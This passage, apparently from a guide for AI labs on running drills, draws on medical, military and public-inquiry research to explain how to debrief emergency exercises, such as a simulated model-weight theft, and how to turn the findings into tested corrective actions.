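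Still, there is good reason to follow the advice, because a debrief limited to failures would miss a lucky success, such as the one that depended on a manager being at her desk. It takes a few seconds to ask what would have happened if she had been on a plane, and that may be the most useful question of the day.

### Recordings and logs

Experimental support for using recordings in debriefs is weaker than one might expect. In *The Comparative Effect of Subjective and Objective After-Action Reviews on Team Performance*, Villado and Arthur (2013) assigned 47 four-person teams to debrief with a recording of their performance, debrief from memory, or not debrief at all. Teams in both debriefing groups performed better, communicated more openly and were more cohesive than teams that didn't debrief, and using a recording made no significant difference.

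With only about 16 teams in each group, the experiment could reliably have detected only a very large difference, of around one standard deviation. But research on medical training supports the same conclusion. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of simulation debriefing* (2014) found no practical difference when instructors added video playback to their debriefs, even though many educators regarded video as the gold standard.

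Computer logs are probably more useful to an AI lab than these results suggest. A log can show something that nobody in the room knew, such as the copying that continued through a second access key in the earlier drill, while a video of four people at a table mostly shows them things they already remember. So the lab should bring the logs to the debrief and doesn't need to film the meeting room.

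Participants don't have to be in one place for a debrief. *The comparative effectiveness of distributed and colocated team after-action reviews* (2016) reports an experiment with 123 four-person teams, in which some teams debriefed remotely, some face to face, and some not at all. The teams that debriefed outperformed those that didn't.

### Who should lead

Medical educators have argued for years about the facilitator's role in debriefing, partly because good facilitators are expensive. *Frameworks and quality measures used for debriefing in team-based simulation* (2018) calls the debriefer's skill the strongest independent predictor of a simulation's quality, and says many educators feel underprepared for the role. Direct comparisons of debriefing styles are less clear. Cheng, Eppich and colleagues reviewed debriefing in medical simulation in *Debriefing for technology-enhanced simulation*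 (2014). Their group's summary on the ICE Blog, *Effective Debriefing Tips for Simulation-based Medical Education*, reports that simulation with debriefing works, but that only a handful of studies had compared styles and that most described their debriefs poorly.

*Exploring in-person self-led debriefings for groups of learners in simulation-based education* (Kumar and Somerville, 2024) reviewed 18 studies of groups that debriefed without a trained facilitator. It concluded that a self-led debrief is better than none, and that it may work as well as a facilitated one for people who are already qualified or have debriefed before.

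One of the better trials in their review, by Boet and colleagues in Toronto, used 36 operating room teams, each with a trainee surgeon, a trainee anesthetist and a nurse. The teams handled a ten-minute simulated crisis, debriefed for 20 minutes, and then handled another. Teamwork improved about as much in the 17 teams that ran their own debriefing as in the 19 that had a facilitator. But the teams without a facilitator relied heavily on a printed form and talked over each other more.

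Even a short debrief can help. In a Swiss trial by Kündig and colleagues, medical students had three minutes between two simulated cardiac arrests. Those who used the time to debrief from written instructions improved more on two of three measures, including the share of time their hands were on the patient. Their defibrillator use didn't improve in the same way and may have got worse, though that difference could easily have been due to chance.

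Debriefs with a facilitator worked better in other trials. For example, in an experiment by Kim and De Gagne, Korean nursing students performed better after a facilitated debrief. Many of the studies in the review measured satisfaction or confidence instead of performance, and most participants were students, who may need more help than experienced engineers do.

The newest comparison, *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training* (Sohlin, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 12 pairs of doctors and nurses in Copenhagen to debrief with or without a facilitator. Both groups used the same script. A month later, teamwork had improved in both, with no significant difference between them. But participants rated the self-guided debriefs lower, at 4.9 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for the facilitated ones. Only ten pairs finished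 the trial, so it can't show that the methods are equally good. The same researchers have published a protocol for a larger trial.

A sensible policy is to let teams debrief themselves with a one-page form after small drills, such as a test of the night-time pager, and to use a trained facilitator after large ones. Large drills bring together people of different ranks from several departments, who may have good reasons not to say what they think. The trials of four students and a mannequin don't reproduce that problem. The facilitator should come from outside the teams involved and shouldn't manage anyone in the room.

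Kumar and Somerville also found some evidence for combining the two methods. A lab could give each team 20 minutes alone with the form before the facilitated session. People would then arrive with their own list of problems, which would make it harder for the facilitator to impose one.

### A 90-minute debrief

This agenda suits a live drill of several hours with about a dozen participants:

| Minutes | Step | What happens |
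|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Opening | The facilitator explains the purpose, says who will see the notes, and asks people to assume that everyone was trying to do a good job |
| 5–15 | Reactions | Each person says briefly how the drill felt and what is still bothering them |
| 15–35 | Timeline | The group agrees on what happened, what each person knew at the time, and what they believed |
| 35–70 | Analysis | The group examines two or three moments in depth, including one that went well |
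| 70–80 | Observers' lists | The observers read out the problems they saw, and the group discusses any it missed |
| 80–90 | Closing | Each person names one thing they will do differently, and the group lists the problems that somebody else has to fix |

The ninety-minute length is a judgment based on the size of the drill, not a research finding. The debriefs in the studies were much shorter, but they often followed a ten-minute scenario with about five people. In the 2013 analysis, longer debriefs were no more effective than shorter ones. A lab that has tested only its rollback tool can debrief in 15 minutes.

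The ten minutes for reactions have a practical purpose, though engineers may see them as a luxury. Someone who thinks she humiliated herself in front of the head of research will spend the timeline review preparing her defense. Once she has said "I felt stupid when I realized there was a second key," others often admit that they missed it too. *Improving Newborn Resuscitation by Making Every Birth a Learning Event* notes that most medical debriefing methods deal with emotional reactions before turning to what went well and what to improve.

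Covering only two or three moments is hard, since a good drill will produce twenty problems. Concentrating on a few critical issues is one of twelve practices that Allen and colleagues list from research on medical teams. The facilitator should choose these issues during the drill, starting with the objectives and then adding any point where events surprised the participants. The other problems can go to whoever writes the after-action report.

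Another of the twelve practices is to keep the delay between the drill and the debrief short. After a drill that ends at midnight, people are too tired for a full debrief, but they can spend ten minutes writing down what they believed at each stage. They should do this before they discuss the drill, because they will soon start to remember a shared version of events instead of their own. The full debrief can then wait until Monday.

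The debrief should go into everyone's calendar when the drill does. Sohlin and colleagues needed 12 meetings and 182 emails to schedule the tests for 24 doctors and nurses, and then rescheduled each pair an average of three times. A lab that waits until after the drill to find 90 minutes when an executive, a lawyer and the on-call crew are all free will probably have similar trouble.

### Rebuilding the timeline before judging it

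The US Army's training centers start a review with what the unit intended to do, then establish what happened, moment by moment, and only then discuss causes. The order matters because people who start with causes tend to argue about events they remember differently. For example, the incident commander may think the engineer was slow to call, while the engineer thinks she called and nobody answered.

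The facilitator can put the log on a screen with an empty column beside it for what people believed. At each important entry, everyone involved says what they knew and what they thought was happening. Nobody may comment yet on whether a belief was reasonable. If somebody says "you should have checked the second key," the facilitator writes it on a separate board and returns to the timeline.

The useful lessons usually come from gaps between the two columns. In the drill with the second access key, the group can ask why the engineer and the incident commander thought the copying had stopped. It may discover that the access tool displays a green tick as soon as it receives a request, whether or not the connection has closed.

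This step also gives some protection against a bad debrief, which may be worse than none if the team leaves confident in a false account of events. Allen and colleagues warn that an ineffective debrief can reinforce such an account, spread responsibility until nobody feels responsible, and encourage groupthink.

### Debriefing with good judgment

Facilitators who want to be kind often hide their opinions in questions. They ask "Do you think forty minutes was a bit long?" when they obviously think it was. The participant has to guess the answer the facilitator wants, and learns that the facilitator's questions aren't sincere.

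Jenny Rudolph and colleagues, who trained medical simulation instructors in Boston, proposed an alternative in the 2000s called "debriefing with good judgment." They argued that facilitators can't avoid having judgments and should state them openly, while staying curious about why the participant acted as they did. In their theory, people act on a "frame," their understanding of the situation, which usually makes the action seem sensible. If a facilitator corrects only the action, the frame will produce the same mistake in the next emergency.

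The technique is called advocacy-inquiry. In the advocacy half, the facilitator describes a specific thing they saw and explains why it concerned or impressed them. In the inquiry half, they ask an open question about what the person was thinking. Combining the two keeps the facilitator from lecturing and makes the question less likely to feel like an interrogation.

Suppose the on-call engineer in a live drill on weight theft opens an alert at 22:04 but doesn't call the incident commander until 22:44, when 60% of the dummy file has already been taken. If the debriefer asks the obvious question, "Why didn't you escalate sooner?", the engineer will probably hear an accusation and answer "You're right, I should have." The report will then recommend that staff escalate promptly, which they already knew they should do.

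A facilitator using advocacy-inquiry might begin like this: "You opened the alert at 22:04 and called at 22:44. That worried me, because the file was leaving the whole time and only the commander could close the connections. But I could see you working hard for all forty minutes. What did you think was going on?"

"I wanted to be sure it was real," the engineer says.

The facilitator asks the participant what would have made her sure, rather than writing down "overcautious" and stopping there. She says she was trying to rule out the Friday backup, which meant searching the job schedule and then finding out who owned the account. "The plan says to page the commander for a confirmed theft," she adds. "I hadn't confirmed anything."

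The facilitator asks the others how they read that line. Two more engineers say they would have waited. The commander, who wrote the plan, is surprised, because he meant the line to cover anything the engineer couldn't explain within five minutes.

"Suppose the plan had said five minutes," the facilitator says. "Would you have called at 22:09?"

The engineer thinks about it. "Maybe not. I paged someone in March for what turned out to be a backup. The next morning someone posted in the team channel asking whether people actually read the instructions."

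The lab now has two causes to work on. It can change "confirmed" to "unexplained after five minutes" that afternoon. The fear of embarrassment will take longer to fix, and the new wording may not help much until staff see a commander thank someone for a false alarm.

The facilitator followed up by asking what would have made the engineer sure, which turned a vague motive into a list of actions. Asking the rest of the group showed that she wasn't the only one with the problem. The facilitator also asked about a different plan to test whether the wording could explain the delay on its own, and learned about the March message.

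Her explanation might still be wrong. People often don't know exactly why they did something, and they can sincerely come up with a reason afterwards. The facilitator can check the logs for her searches of the job schedule, and the lab can look at how long other engineers waited before their last few pages. If they all called within five minutes, the wording of the plan probably wasn't the main problem.

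### Choosing a method with PEARLS

Advocacy-inquiry takes time, and a facilitator who uses it on every small mistake won't finish. PEARLS, short for Promoting Excellence and Reflective Learning in Simulation, is a framework that helps them decide when to use it. Walter Eppich and Adam Cheng published it for medical educators in 2015. It divides a debrief into reactions, description, analysis and summary, much like the agenda above, and offers three approaches for the analysis:

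- Participants assess themselves by listing what went well and what they would change. This is quick and needs little skill, so it suits routine problems and teams without a trained facilitator.
- The facilitator explores one event in depth, for example with advocacy-inquiry. This is best when somebody did something puzzling or when a decision had serious consequences.
- The facilitator simply tells people the answer. This is appropriate when they lacked a fact or a technical skill and there is nothing deeper to discover.

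If a lawyer didn't know about Europe's five-day reporting deadline, the facilitator should explain it and move on. If the lawyer knew the deadline and still advised waiting, the reason is worth discussing for ten minutes.

PEARLS comes with a written script that helps first-time facilitators. Sohlin and colleagues' trial shows that people can use an adapted version without a facilitator, but because both groups received it, the trial doesn't show that it works better than another framework. *More Than 1 Way 2 Debrief*, a review of methods for medical simulation, describes many alternatives but by design doesn't grade the evidence for them. A lab can reasonably choose whichever framework its facilitators find easiest and concentrate on practicing it.

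### Psychological safety and rank

The group could learn from the engineer's remark about March only because she was willing to make it. Psychological safety is the shared belief that people in a group can admit a mistake, ask a basic question or disagree without being punished or humiliated. It doesn't require comfort. A discussion of why 60% of a file got out should be uncomfortable, and a group that feels too relaxed may be avoiding the subject.

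Research on performance appraisals has found that when people expect a rating to have consequences, they become more defensive and share less information, and the ratings become less accurate. A debrief may have the same problem if an engineer's bonus depends on the drill, and a friendly introduction from the facilitator can't fix it.

People are even less likely to speak candidly in front of someone senior. If the manager who posted the message in March had been at the debrief, the engineer would probably have stopped at "I wanted to be sure it was real." The facilitator should find out beforehand who manages whom and speak privately to anyone who might be reluctant to talk. Participants can also submit written comments before the meeting for the facilitator to raise without naming the writer, although others in a group of twelve will often guess who it was.

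The debrief should include senior people, because a lab may need to know why an executive took half an hour to approve a shutdown, and only the executive can explain that. They should talk about their own mistakes early and leave everyone else's until late in the session. An executive who admits, "I didn't pick up the first call because I assumed it was a test," makes it easier for others to be honest. But others will find it much harder to disagree if the same person says in the first five minutes, "I thought the response was generally strong."

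If people still won't talk in front of their managers, the facilitator can hold a separate session for junior staff and bring the findings to the full group. Separate sessions should be temporary because they lose some of the discussion between junior staff and managers. Staff who can't mention a false alarm in a debrief are also unlikely to challenge an executive during a real emergency.

### Hindsight

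Once people know how something turned out, they tend to believe it was predictable, which is called hindsight bias. A related mistake is to judge a decision by its result. Ellis and Davidi cite a 1984 study by Zakay, who found that managers were more likely to rate a past decision as good if it had turned out well, and that they treated the outcome as the most important sign of a decision's quality.

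Drills are especially prone to hindsight bias because somebody wrote the ending in advance. Everyone in the debrief knows that the traffic was a theft, but the engineer who saw the alert at 22:04 didn't. If 19 of the last 20 alerts like this one had been backups, spending five minutes on a check was sensible. Spending forty minutes is much harder to defend, but the group can see the difference only if it remembers the other 19 alerts.

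To correct for the bias, the facilitator can ask, "If this had been a backup, would we be criticizing her for waiting, or thanking her for not waking everyone up?" If the answer changes with the ending, the group is judging her by luck. The facilitator can also show the alert and the first few minutes of the log to an engineer who wasn't in the drill and doesn't know how it ended, then ask what she would do. If she would wait too, the lab has learned something about its alerts, and blaming the first engineer makes little sense.

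The planner's list of acceptable decisions, written before the drill, also helps, but it may already contain the bias because the planner knew the ending too.

### Blameless review and its critics

Many software companies hold blameless reviews, in which participants assume that people acted reasonably given what they knew, look for causes in tools, plans and incentives, and don't punish anyone for what they disclose. Medical debriefing has a similar rule, which *Improving Newborn Resuscitation by Making Every Birth a Learning Event* describes as a basic assumption that everyone involved is doing their best and wants to improve.

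The main argument for debriefing without blame is that a lab needs information only its staff have. For example, only the engineer herself could have known that she hesitated because of a message in March. If the lab reprimands her for waiting, staff will stop sharing such details, and the word "confirmed" will still be in the plan when the next engineer goes on call. Blame also tends to end an investigation too soon, because people think they have found the cause once they have found someone to blame.

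The objection to a blameless review is that it lets people escape responsibility by attributing every failure to "the system." An engineer who ignores the same alert in three drills may simply be careless, and careful colleagues will resent it. "We don't do blame here" is also a poor answer to members of the public who may be harmed if a company loses the weights of a dangerous model. Allen and colleagues warn that bad debriefs can diffuse responsibility, which suggests that this worry is realistic.

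Defenders reply that a lab can handle sabotage, lying and reckless behavior through a separate process with its own investigators, and keep the debrief for learning. Safety specialists call this a "just culture." To tell an honest error from recklessness, they often ask whether a similarly qualified colleague would have done the same thing in the same situation. Someone who switched off the alert to watch a film would fail this test, but the engineer in the example passes easily because two other engineers said they would also have waited.

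This reply is mostly right, but someone still has to decide which behavior counts as reckless. If that person is the engineer's manager, staff will be cautious about what they say, whatever the policy is called. The lab should publish the rule before the drill and have someone outside the team apply it. The facilitator also mustn't promise more secrecy than the lab can deliver. A court may be able to demand the notes, and it is better to tell participants so at the start.

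People can also feel answerable without facing punishment. *How organizations learn*, a study of post-flight reviews in an Israeli F-16 squadron, found that the reviews corrected errors but also served as social comparison and control. Pilots care what the rest of the squadron thinks. That pressure can encourage high standards, but it can also encourage people to hide mistakes, so a facilitator has to monitor it.

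Much of the accountability that critics want concerns what people do next. The engineer can explain what happened without penalty, and the commander can still be responsible for rewriting the plan by Friday. Executives should be accountable too. If the same broken permission comes up in three debriefs in a row because a vice president keeps postponing the fix, the notes should record that. Attributing the delay to "resource constraints" would protect the person with the most power to fix the problem.

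The research doesn't settle whether blameless debriefs work better than punitive ones. The 2013 meta-analysis left out reviews whose main purpose was evaluation, so it can't compare the two. The case for blameless debriefs rests on the appraisal research and practical experience. It is strongest for drills, where nobody has been hurt and the purpose is to find mistakes before a real incident.

A real theft is different because someone in the room might have helped the thief. The assumption that everyone was doing their best could then be false, and an open discussion of the timeline would show an accomplice what the investigators know. The lab may have to limit the first debrief to people the investigators have cleared and hold the wider one later. Staff should know about this exception in advance, or they may take an ordinary delay as a sign that the company suspects them.

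## Turning findings into changes that get made

The list of problems from a debrief does no good until somebody acts on it. Two British public inquiries offer unusually detailed evidence of how organizations fail to act. The inquiries could demand documents and question officials, so they could trace a finding from an exercise through the meetings where someone might have dealt with it. Because such inquiries follow disasters, they can't show how often organizations drop their findings.

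### Winchester Accord and the Manchester Arena attack

In May 2016, Greater Manchester's emergency services rehearsed a terrorist attack at a shopping center in an exercise called Winchester Accord. Firefighters and paramedics expected the police to call them to an agreed meeting point, where commanders would discuss which areas were safe enough to enter. BBC News' *Manchester Arena attack* reports that, according to a fire officer's evidence to the Manchester Arena inquiry, the police member of the exercise staff eventually had to tell the police firearms commander to contact the other services, and their crews went in an hour and a half late. The inquiry also heard that a police inspector had refused them access, according to ITV News' *Arena Inquiry* (2021).

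The police plan relied heavily on the force duty officer, an inspector who took initial command of any major incident. During the exercise this officer had far too much to do, especially in the early stages. But the organizers were also testing whether the officer could work from police headquarters instead of the control room. According to the trade-press commentary *A Litany of Failure*, the police therefore misjudged the cause of the overload and didn't recognize that it was likely wherever the officer worked.

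They had at least two more chances to correct the explanation. About six months before the attack, the police inspectorate raised its concerns with an assistant chief constable, according to Ng (2021), in *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry*. An inspector warned that the duty officer could become overburdened and that the force had to act urgently. In a tabletop exercise in March 2017, a duty officer said there would be no time to open a call with the other services and keep them informed.

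The fire service responded to Winchester Accord with joint briefings, arranged by one of its officers and a colleague. They took place in January and February 2017, about eight months after the exercise. The officer told the inquiry that it took time to coordinate senior officers' diaries and develop the training. The briefings could remind everyone how the services were supposed to work together, but they couldn't free up time for the duty officer to make the call.

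On May 22, 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the end of a concert at the Manchester Arena. After false reports of gunshots, the police duty officer, Dale Sexton, declared Operation Plato, the police plan for an armed attacker on the move. The plan required telling the fire and ambulance services, which Sexton didn't do. By 26 minutes after the explosion, people were having trouble reaching Sexton by phone. For about the first 40 minutes, only one paramedic was in the room where the bomb had gone off, and fire crews took two hours to arrive.

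The inquiry's chairman, Sir John Saunders, concluded that Sexton "simply had too much to do" (Police Professional, *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*, 2022). Sexton disagreed, telling the inquiry that he had deliberately stayed silent because he feared the other services would hold back their staff. Saunders rejected this account and called Winchester Accord a "significant missed opportunity." He found in the Manchester Arena Inquiry's report (2022) that John Atkinson, one of the dead, would probably have survived if the emergency response had been better.

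The duty officer's overload came up in a live exercise, an inspection and a tabletop exercise, so coincidence is a poor explanation. Hindsight could still make the connection look stronger than it was, because Greater Manchester Police had held more than 100 relevant exercises in the previous two years, and anyone looking back was likely to find one that resembled the attack. The Independent describes another, in July 2016, that simulated an attack in the same room. In a 2022 Greater Manchester Police statement, the chief constable admitted that the force had not acted on earlier exercises that could have reduced the duty officer's burden. Nobody can be sure that acting on them would have saved Atkinson, because much else went wrong. For instance, the police had three versions of the Plato plan, and officers disagreed about which one to follow.

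Some fixes came quickly after the attack. Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *GMFRS improvements since 2017* lists three under May 2017, so they took nine days at most. The fire control room began sending a commander to the scene automatically. The three services opened a shared radio channel, which their control rooms test three times a day. New procedures let the services' liaison officers coordinate a response remotely. In June the services added a dedicated phone line to the duty officer. Automatic dispatch sends a commander even if an overworked inspector forgets to call, a safeguard that eight months of arranging briefings had not provided.

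### Exercise Cygnus and the Covid-19 pandemic

In October 2016, more than 950 people from government, the health service, prisons and local agencies spent three days rehearsing a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The scenario began in the seventh week of the outbreak, with up to half the population affected and 200,000 to 400,000 additional deaths to come. The exercise report listed 22 detailed lessons. Its main conclusion was that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic."

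The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* describes what happened next. In February 2017, a ministerial committee on national threats discussed pandemic flu, but nobody mentioned the main conclusion. The members did agree to consider keeping non-essential workers at home, to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and to look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board then drew up a work plan that left out all three ideas. The committee never met again, so it had no chance to catch the omissions.

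The board's work soon fell behind. In August 2017, a senior official warned that the Department of Health had not committed enough resources. All the work was originally due by early 2018, but that spring ministers were still proposing another year of it. The board didn't meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while the government was moving staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. The board next met on January 23, 2020, when Covid-19 was already spreading.

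Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that he had been reassured to hear about the board because it meant there was a structure with resources to do the work. An AI lab executive could easily make the same mistake on hearing that a "remediation program" is under way. The executive would learn more by asking which fault the program has fixed since the last meeting, and how anyone knows it is fixed.

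In June 2020, officials reviewed the 22 lessons and judged that the government had fully addressed eight, partly addressed six, and was still working on the other eight, according to an analysis published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). That means 36% were fully addressed after almost four years, and even this figure may be too high. The officials compared the lessons with the government's plans and policies, so a lesson could count as addressed without anyone testing the change.

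Still, completing all 22 would not have prepared the country for Covid-19. The exercise concerned flu, and because it began in week seven, participants couldn't practice stopping the disease early. A smaller drill in February 2016, Exercise Alice, came closer. It rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, and produced 12 actions. They included writing a briefing paper on how South Korea had handled its own outbreak and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody completed those two. In September 2020, the department acknowledged that a fuller understanding of the response in Asia might have helped it start building testing systems earlier.

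The inquiry concluded that exercise reports had become "an end in themselves." It recommended that the UK's four governments hold a joint pandemic exercise at least every three years. Within three months of any civil emergency exercise, they should publish the findings, and within six, an action plan naming the organization responsible for each step. They should keep these documents in a shared archive and report to their legislatures at least every three years on which recommendations they had accepted or rejected, their progress, and what it would cost to live with the remaining risks.

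These proposals would make findings harder to lose or hide. They don't explicitly require anyone to test the changes, although a later exercise could test them. A lab should move much faster than a government. It can usually write the report and assign the actions within two weeks, while participants still remember why each action matters.

Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, was the first chance to see the new approach in practice. On three days between September 18 and October 30, participants worked through the emergence, containment and mitigation of a pandemic caused by a new virus from a fictional island (government description in Parallel Parliament, 2025). Unlike Cygnus, it included the early stage, when a country might still contain the disease. The UK government used early findings in its *Pandemic preparedness strategy* and promised a full report in winter 2026.

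That is more than a year after the third exercise day. The government can reply that the exercise wasn't over. A minister explained in Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025* that the government planned a final phase on recovery for the summer of 2026. But an organization that sets its reporting deadline from the last phase can postpone the report by adding phases. A lab that runs a drill in several parts should publish findings internally after each part. It is too early to judge whether Pegasus has changed how the country would respond, because a new strategy is planned but not yet in place.

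### Why the same lessons come back

American emergency services have had similar trouble. For *Lessons We Don't Learn*, Donahue and Tuohy (2006) reviewed reports on major US disasters and consulted experienced emergency managers. They kept finding the same complaints about unclear command, failed communications, weak planning and a shortage of resources. In their account, the obstacles begin after someone has identified the lesson. Agencies worry about blame when they write reports, nobody is clearly responsible for the follow-up, and agencies lose funding and attention before they finish the slow work of changing habits.

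In *Use of After Action Reports (AARs) to Promote Organizational and Systems Learning in Emergency Preparedness* (2012), Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger examined after-action reports from US health agencies and found that similar problems arose in emergencies as different as hurricanes and the 2009 flu pandemic. They considered the reports useful for spotting such patterns, especially if agencies wrote them consistently and analyzed what caused the problems.

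Both studies rely on what people remembered or chose to write down. Broad labels can also exaggerate how often a lesson repeats. "Poor communication" might mean a dead radio in one emergency and an unanswered email in the next, and fixing the first would not prevent the second. A lab should therefore describe a repeated finding specifically enough for someone to check whether it has happened before, such as "The on-call engineer could not revoke access."

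### Strong and weak corrective actions

Even a finding with an owner and a deadline can lead to a useless change. To help hospitals avoid this, patient safety specialists at the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed a ranking of corrective actions by how little they depend on people remembering to do the right thing:

| Strength | In a hospital | In an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Fit connectors that physically can't join the wrong tubes | Software closes any connection that sends out too much data |
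| Intermediate | Give staff a checklist, or add a nurse to the shift | Give the incident commander a one-page card, or put a second engineer on call |
| Weak | Retrain staff, write a new policy, or put up a warning sign | Email engineers to remind them to escalate sooner |

Weak actions such as training lose their effect as staff leave. If a quarter of a lab's on-call engineers are replaced each year, only about 56% of the people who attended a training session will still be there after two years (0.75² ≈ 0.56), and they may have forgotten it. A data limit built into the network works regardless of who is on call, as long as nobody removes it.

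Hospital investigations seldom recommend strong actions. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert et al., 2018) classified 1,137 recommendations from 227 investigations of serious incidents in the Australian state of Victoria. Only 8% were strong, while 44% were intermediate and 48% weak, and 72% of the investigations made no strong recommendation. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg et al., 2017) found a similar pattern at a large American teaching hospital. Training was the most common solution, at 20% of the 731 that staff proposed, and several types of incident kept recurring despite repeated investigations.

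A review team can order a training session by itself, finish it within days and close the ticket. A new control takes longer because it needs engineers, money and another department's agreement.

The ranking is based mainly on engineering experience. Neither study measured whether patients were safer after strong actions than after weak ones. A badly designed control can also cause harm, and some problems don't have an engineering solution. If engineers delay calling for help because a colleague once mocked a false alarm, software won't make them feel safer about calling. Training is the right answer when people lack a skill, provided the lab repeats it for new staff.

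Checklists rank in the middle, and they have performed very well in a controlled trial. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, Arriaga and colleagues (2013) studied 17 operating room teams in 106 simulated emergencies, such as severe bleeding or cardiac arrest. Each team handled some emergencies with checklists and others from memory. The teams missed 23% of the key life-saving steps from memory and 6% with checklists.

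The trial shows that a lesson can be more useful written on a checklist than memorized. But it probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because the researchers measured whether teams completed known steps, which are what a checklist contains, and tested them in a simulator, where the checklists were within reach. Surgeons also know the right response to a cardiac arrest far better than anyone knows the right response to a disputed finding about a new AI model. A lab can expect checklists to help most with the routine parts of an emergency, such as saving logs before rebuilding a machine or calling the government contact.

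After the Manchester attack, Saunders similarly recommended that every command role and control room have action cards that work as checklists, with training in their use and regular tests in exercises. A card might have reminded Sexton to tell the other services about Operation Plato, but it would not have given him time to do it, so the police also had to take some work away from the duty officer.

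### One finding from start to finish

In the invented lab from the beginning, a drill revealed that nobody on call could revoke the access of an account that was copying model weights. Only two managers could, and neither was ever on call. The lab could respond in either of these ways:

| | Weak response | Strong response |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Remind on-call engineers how to reach the two managers | Give whoever is on call a single command that disables an account and all its access keys |
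| Owner | "Security team" | The head of infrastructure, by name |
| Deadline | "Next quarter" | 30 days |
| Budget | None | Six weeks of an engineer's time, about $60,000 |
| Completion test | Someone has sent the email | On three different nights, engineers who didn't build the command use it from home on a dummy account with two keys, and all access ends within five minutes |
| Retest | None | An unannounced night drill within 90 days, with a different scenario |

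The weights are still exposed during those 30 days, so the lab also needs a temporary measure. Starting tonight, one of the two managers should be on call, and they can alternate until the command works. The managers will dislike this, which gives them a good reason to help finish the project on time.

Testing the command from home would reveal whether it needs a hardware key locked in the office, and testing with two access keys would show whether it revokes both. The person who built the command shouldn't run the test, because they know steps that the instructions leave out.

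Three successful tests are still weak evidence. A command that works only 70% of the time would pass three independent tests in a row about 34% of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), but ten in a row only about 3% of the time. The lab can get ten results with little effort by having software run the command on a dummy account every week and page the owner if it fails. The weekly test checks only whether the command works, so the night drill is still useful for finding out whether a tired engineer thinks to use it.

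Someone who took over an on-call engineer's account could also use the command to lock out the whole security team. The lab can reduce this risk by limiting the command to removing access and by alerting the incident commander every time anyone uses it. Disabling more than a few accounts could require a second person.

So far the lab has fixed only the fault it found. The fault occurred because nobody had reviewed emergency permissions since the weights moved to a new storage system, and the next move could break them again. A second action should therefore require the dummy-account test to pass in every storage migration before engineers can switch to the new system. The lab should also assign the permission to the duty roster instead of to named people, so that a reorganization doesn't leave it with someone who has moved to another job.

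### What belongs in the after-action report

The main conclusion should come first, in words that an executive can't misread, since ministers managed to discuss Cygnus without mentioning its main conclusion. A useful report for a lab also contains:

- the objectives, with a plain "met" or "not met" for each
- the timeline, including what people believed at the time
- each finding, its likely cause and the evidence for it
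- the corrective actions, with the same details as in the table above
- important things that the drill didn't test
- the results of actions from earlier drills

The evidence matters because organizations can be wrong about their own emergencies. More than nine months after the Manchester attack, senior police officers still hadn't realized that Sexton had never told the other services about Operation Plato. Their chief constable had told an official review that Sexton had told them, and Saunders accepted that he was repeating what others had said. In a lab, the report's writer should link each important claim to a log, a message or a named observer.

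A report with five important actions is usually better than one with forty. Saunders made 149 recommendations and chose to monitor a smaller set in areas where organizations could make substantial progress in the time available. This rule is practical, but a lab that used it alone would put off its hardest problems. The lab should first pick the faults that could do the most damage, then break the large ones into steps that someone can finish within a few weeks. Smaller problems can go on the ordinary maintenance list.

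### Who may close an action

The owner of an action should be able to mark the change as made, but someone else should decide whether it works. For the most serious findings, that could be an incident commander from another team, who will have to rely on the fix in a real emergency. Almost all the senior commanders at the Manchester inquiry said it wasn't their job to check that subordinates had done what they should. Saunders understood their reluctance, since checking takes time and can look like distrust, but he thought it was necessary. Checks are less awkward if the lab makes them routine for every serious action.

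A tracking system needs more than "open" and "closed." These five labels would show where each action stands:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open | Nobody has made the change yet |
| Changed | The owner has made the change, but nobody independent has tested it |
| Tested | The change has passed its completion test |
| Learned | The change has worked in a later drill or a real incident |
| Risk accepted | A named executive has decided not to fix the problem, for written reasons and until a stated date |

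No ticket should close just because it is old, and some actions create duties that recur. In its June 2025 update, the UK Government (2025) marked as closed the inquiry's recommendation on reporting to legislatures at least every three years. Officials may have set up the reports, but someone still has to produce the next one. Before closing an action that creates a recurring duty, a lab should give that duty its own calendar date.

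Once a quarter, directors could get a single page instead of every ticket. It would list overdue serious actions, risks that executives have accepted, and any repeat findings. It should also include how many of the past year's serious findings have reached "learned." The UK's public health agency does something similar once a year. The UKHSA (2025) paper for its advisory board covers lessons from incidents and exercises in 2024 and progress on those from 2023.

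A repeated finding deserves more of the board's time than a new one. A new finding may mean the drills are getting harder. If the same permission is missing for a second year, either the fix failed or somebody decided other work mattered more, and the board should ask which.

### Launch pressure

Engineers who can fix emergency permissions are often busy preparing the next model for release. The release has a date and a revenue forecast, while the fix might not matter for years. Britain's pandemic planners lost staff to other work in much the same way. The Cabinet Office told the inquiry that at least 32 events since 2009 had forced it to reprioritize its work on emergencies. When interruptions are that frequent, a schedule that allows for none is unrealistic.

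A lab can reserve staff time for fixes in advance, for instance one engineer in ten for the month after a large drill. It can also make certain fixes a condition of launch. If a drill shows that staff can't roll back a model, the lab shouldn't release its successor until they can. An executive could still overrule this, but would have to sign a "risk accepted" entry with an end date, which the board would see.

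The rule may lead people to avoid writing down anything that could delay a launch, or to describe a serious fault as minor. It should therefore apply only to faults that affect the product being launched. Someone outside the product team should set the severity, ideally before the launch date is close. A temporary measure can also be enough. If two engineers can roll back the system by hand and both are on duty for launch week, the lab may not need to wait for the automatic tool.

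The same pressure affects whether anyone looks for findings at all. A company that holds a retrospective only "if needed," as OpenAI's framework allows, will find it easiest to skip one just before a launch.

### Fear of lawsuits

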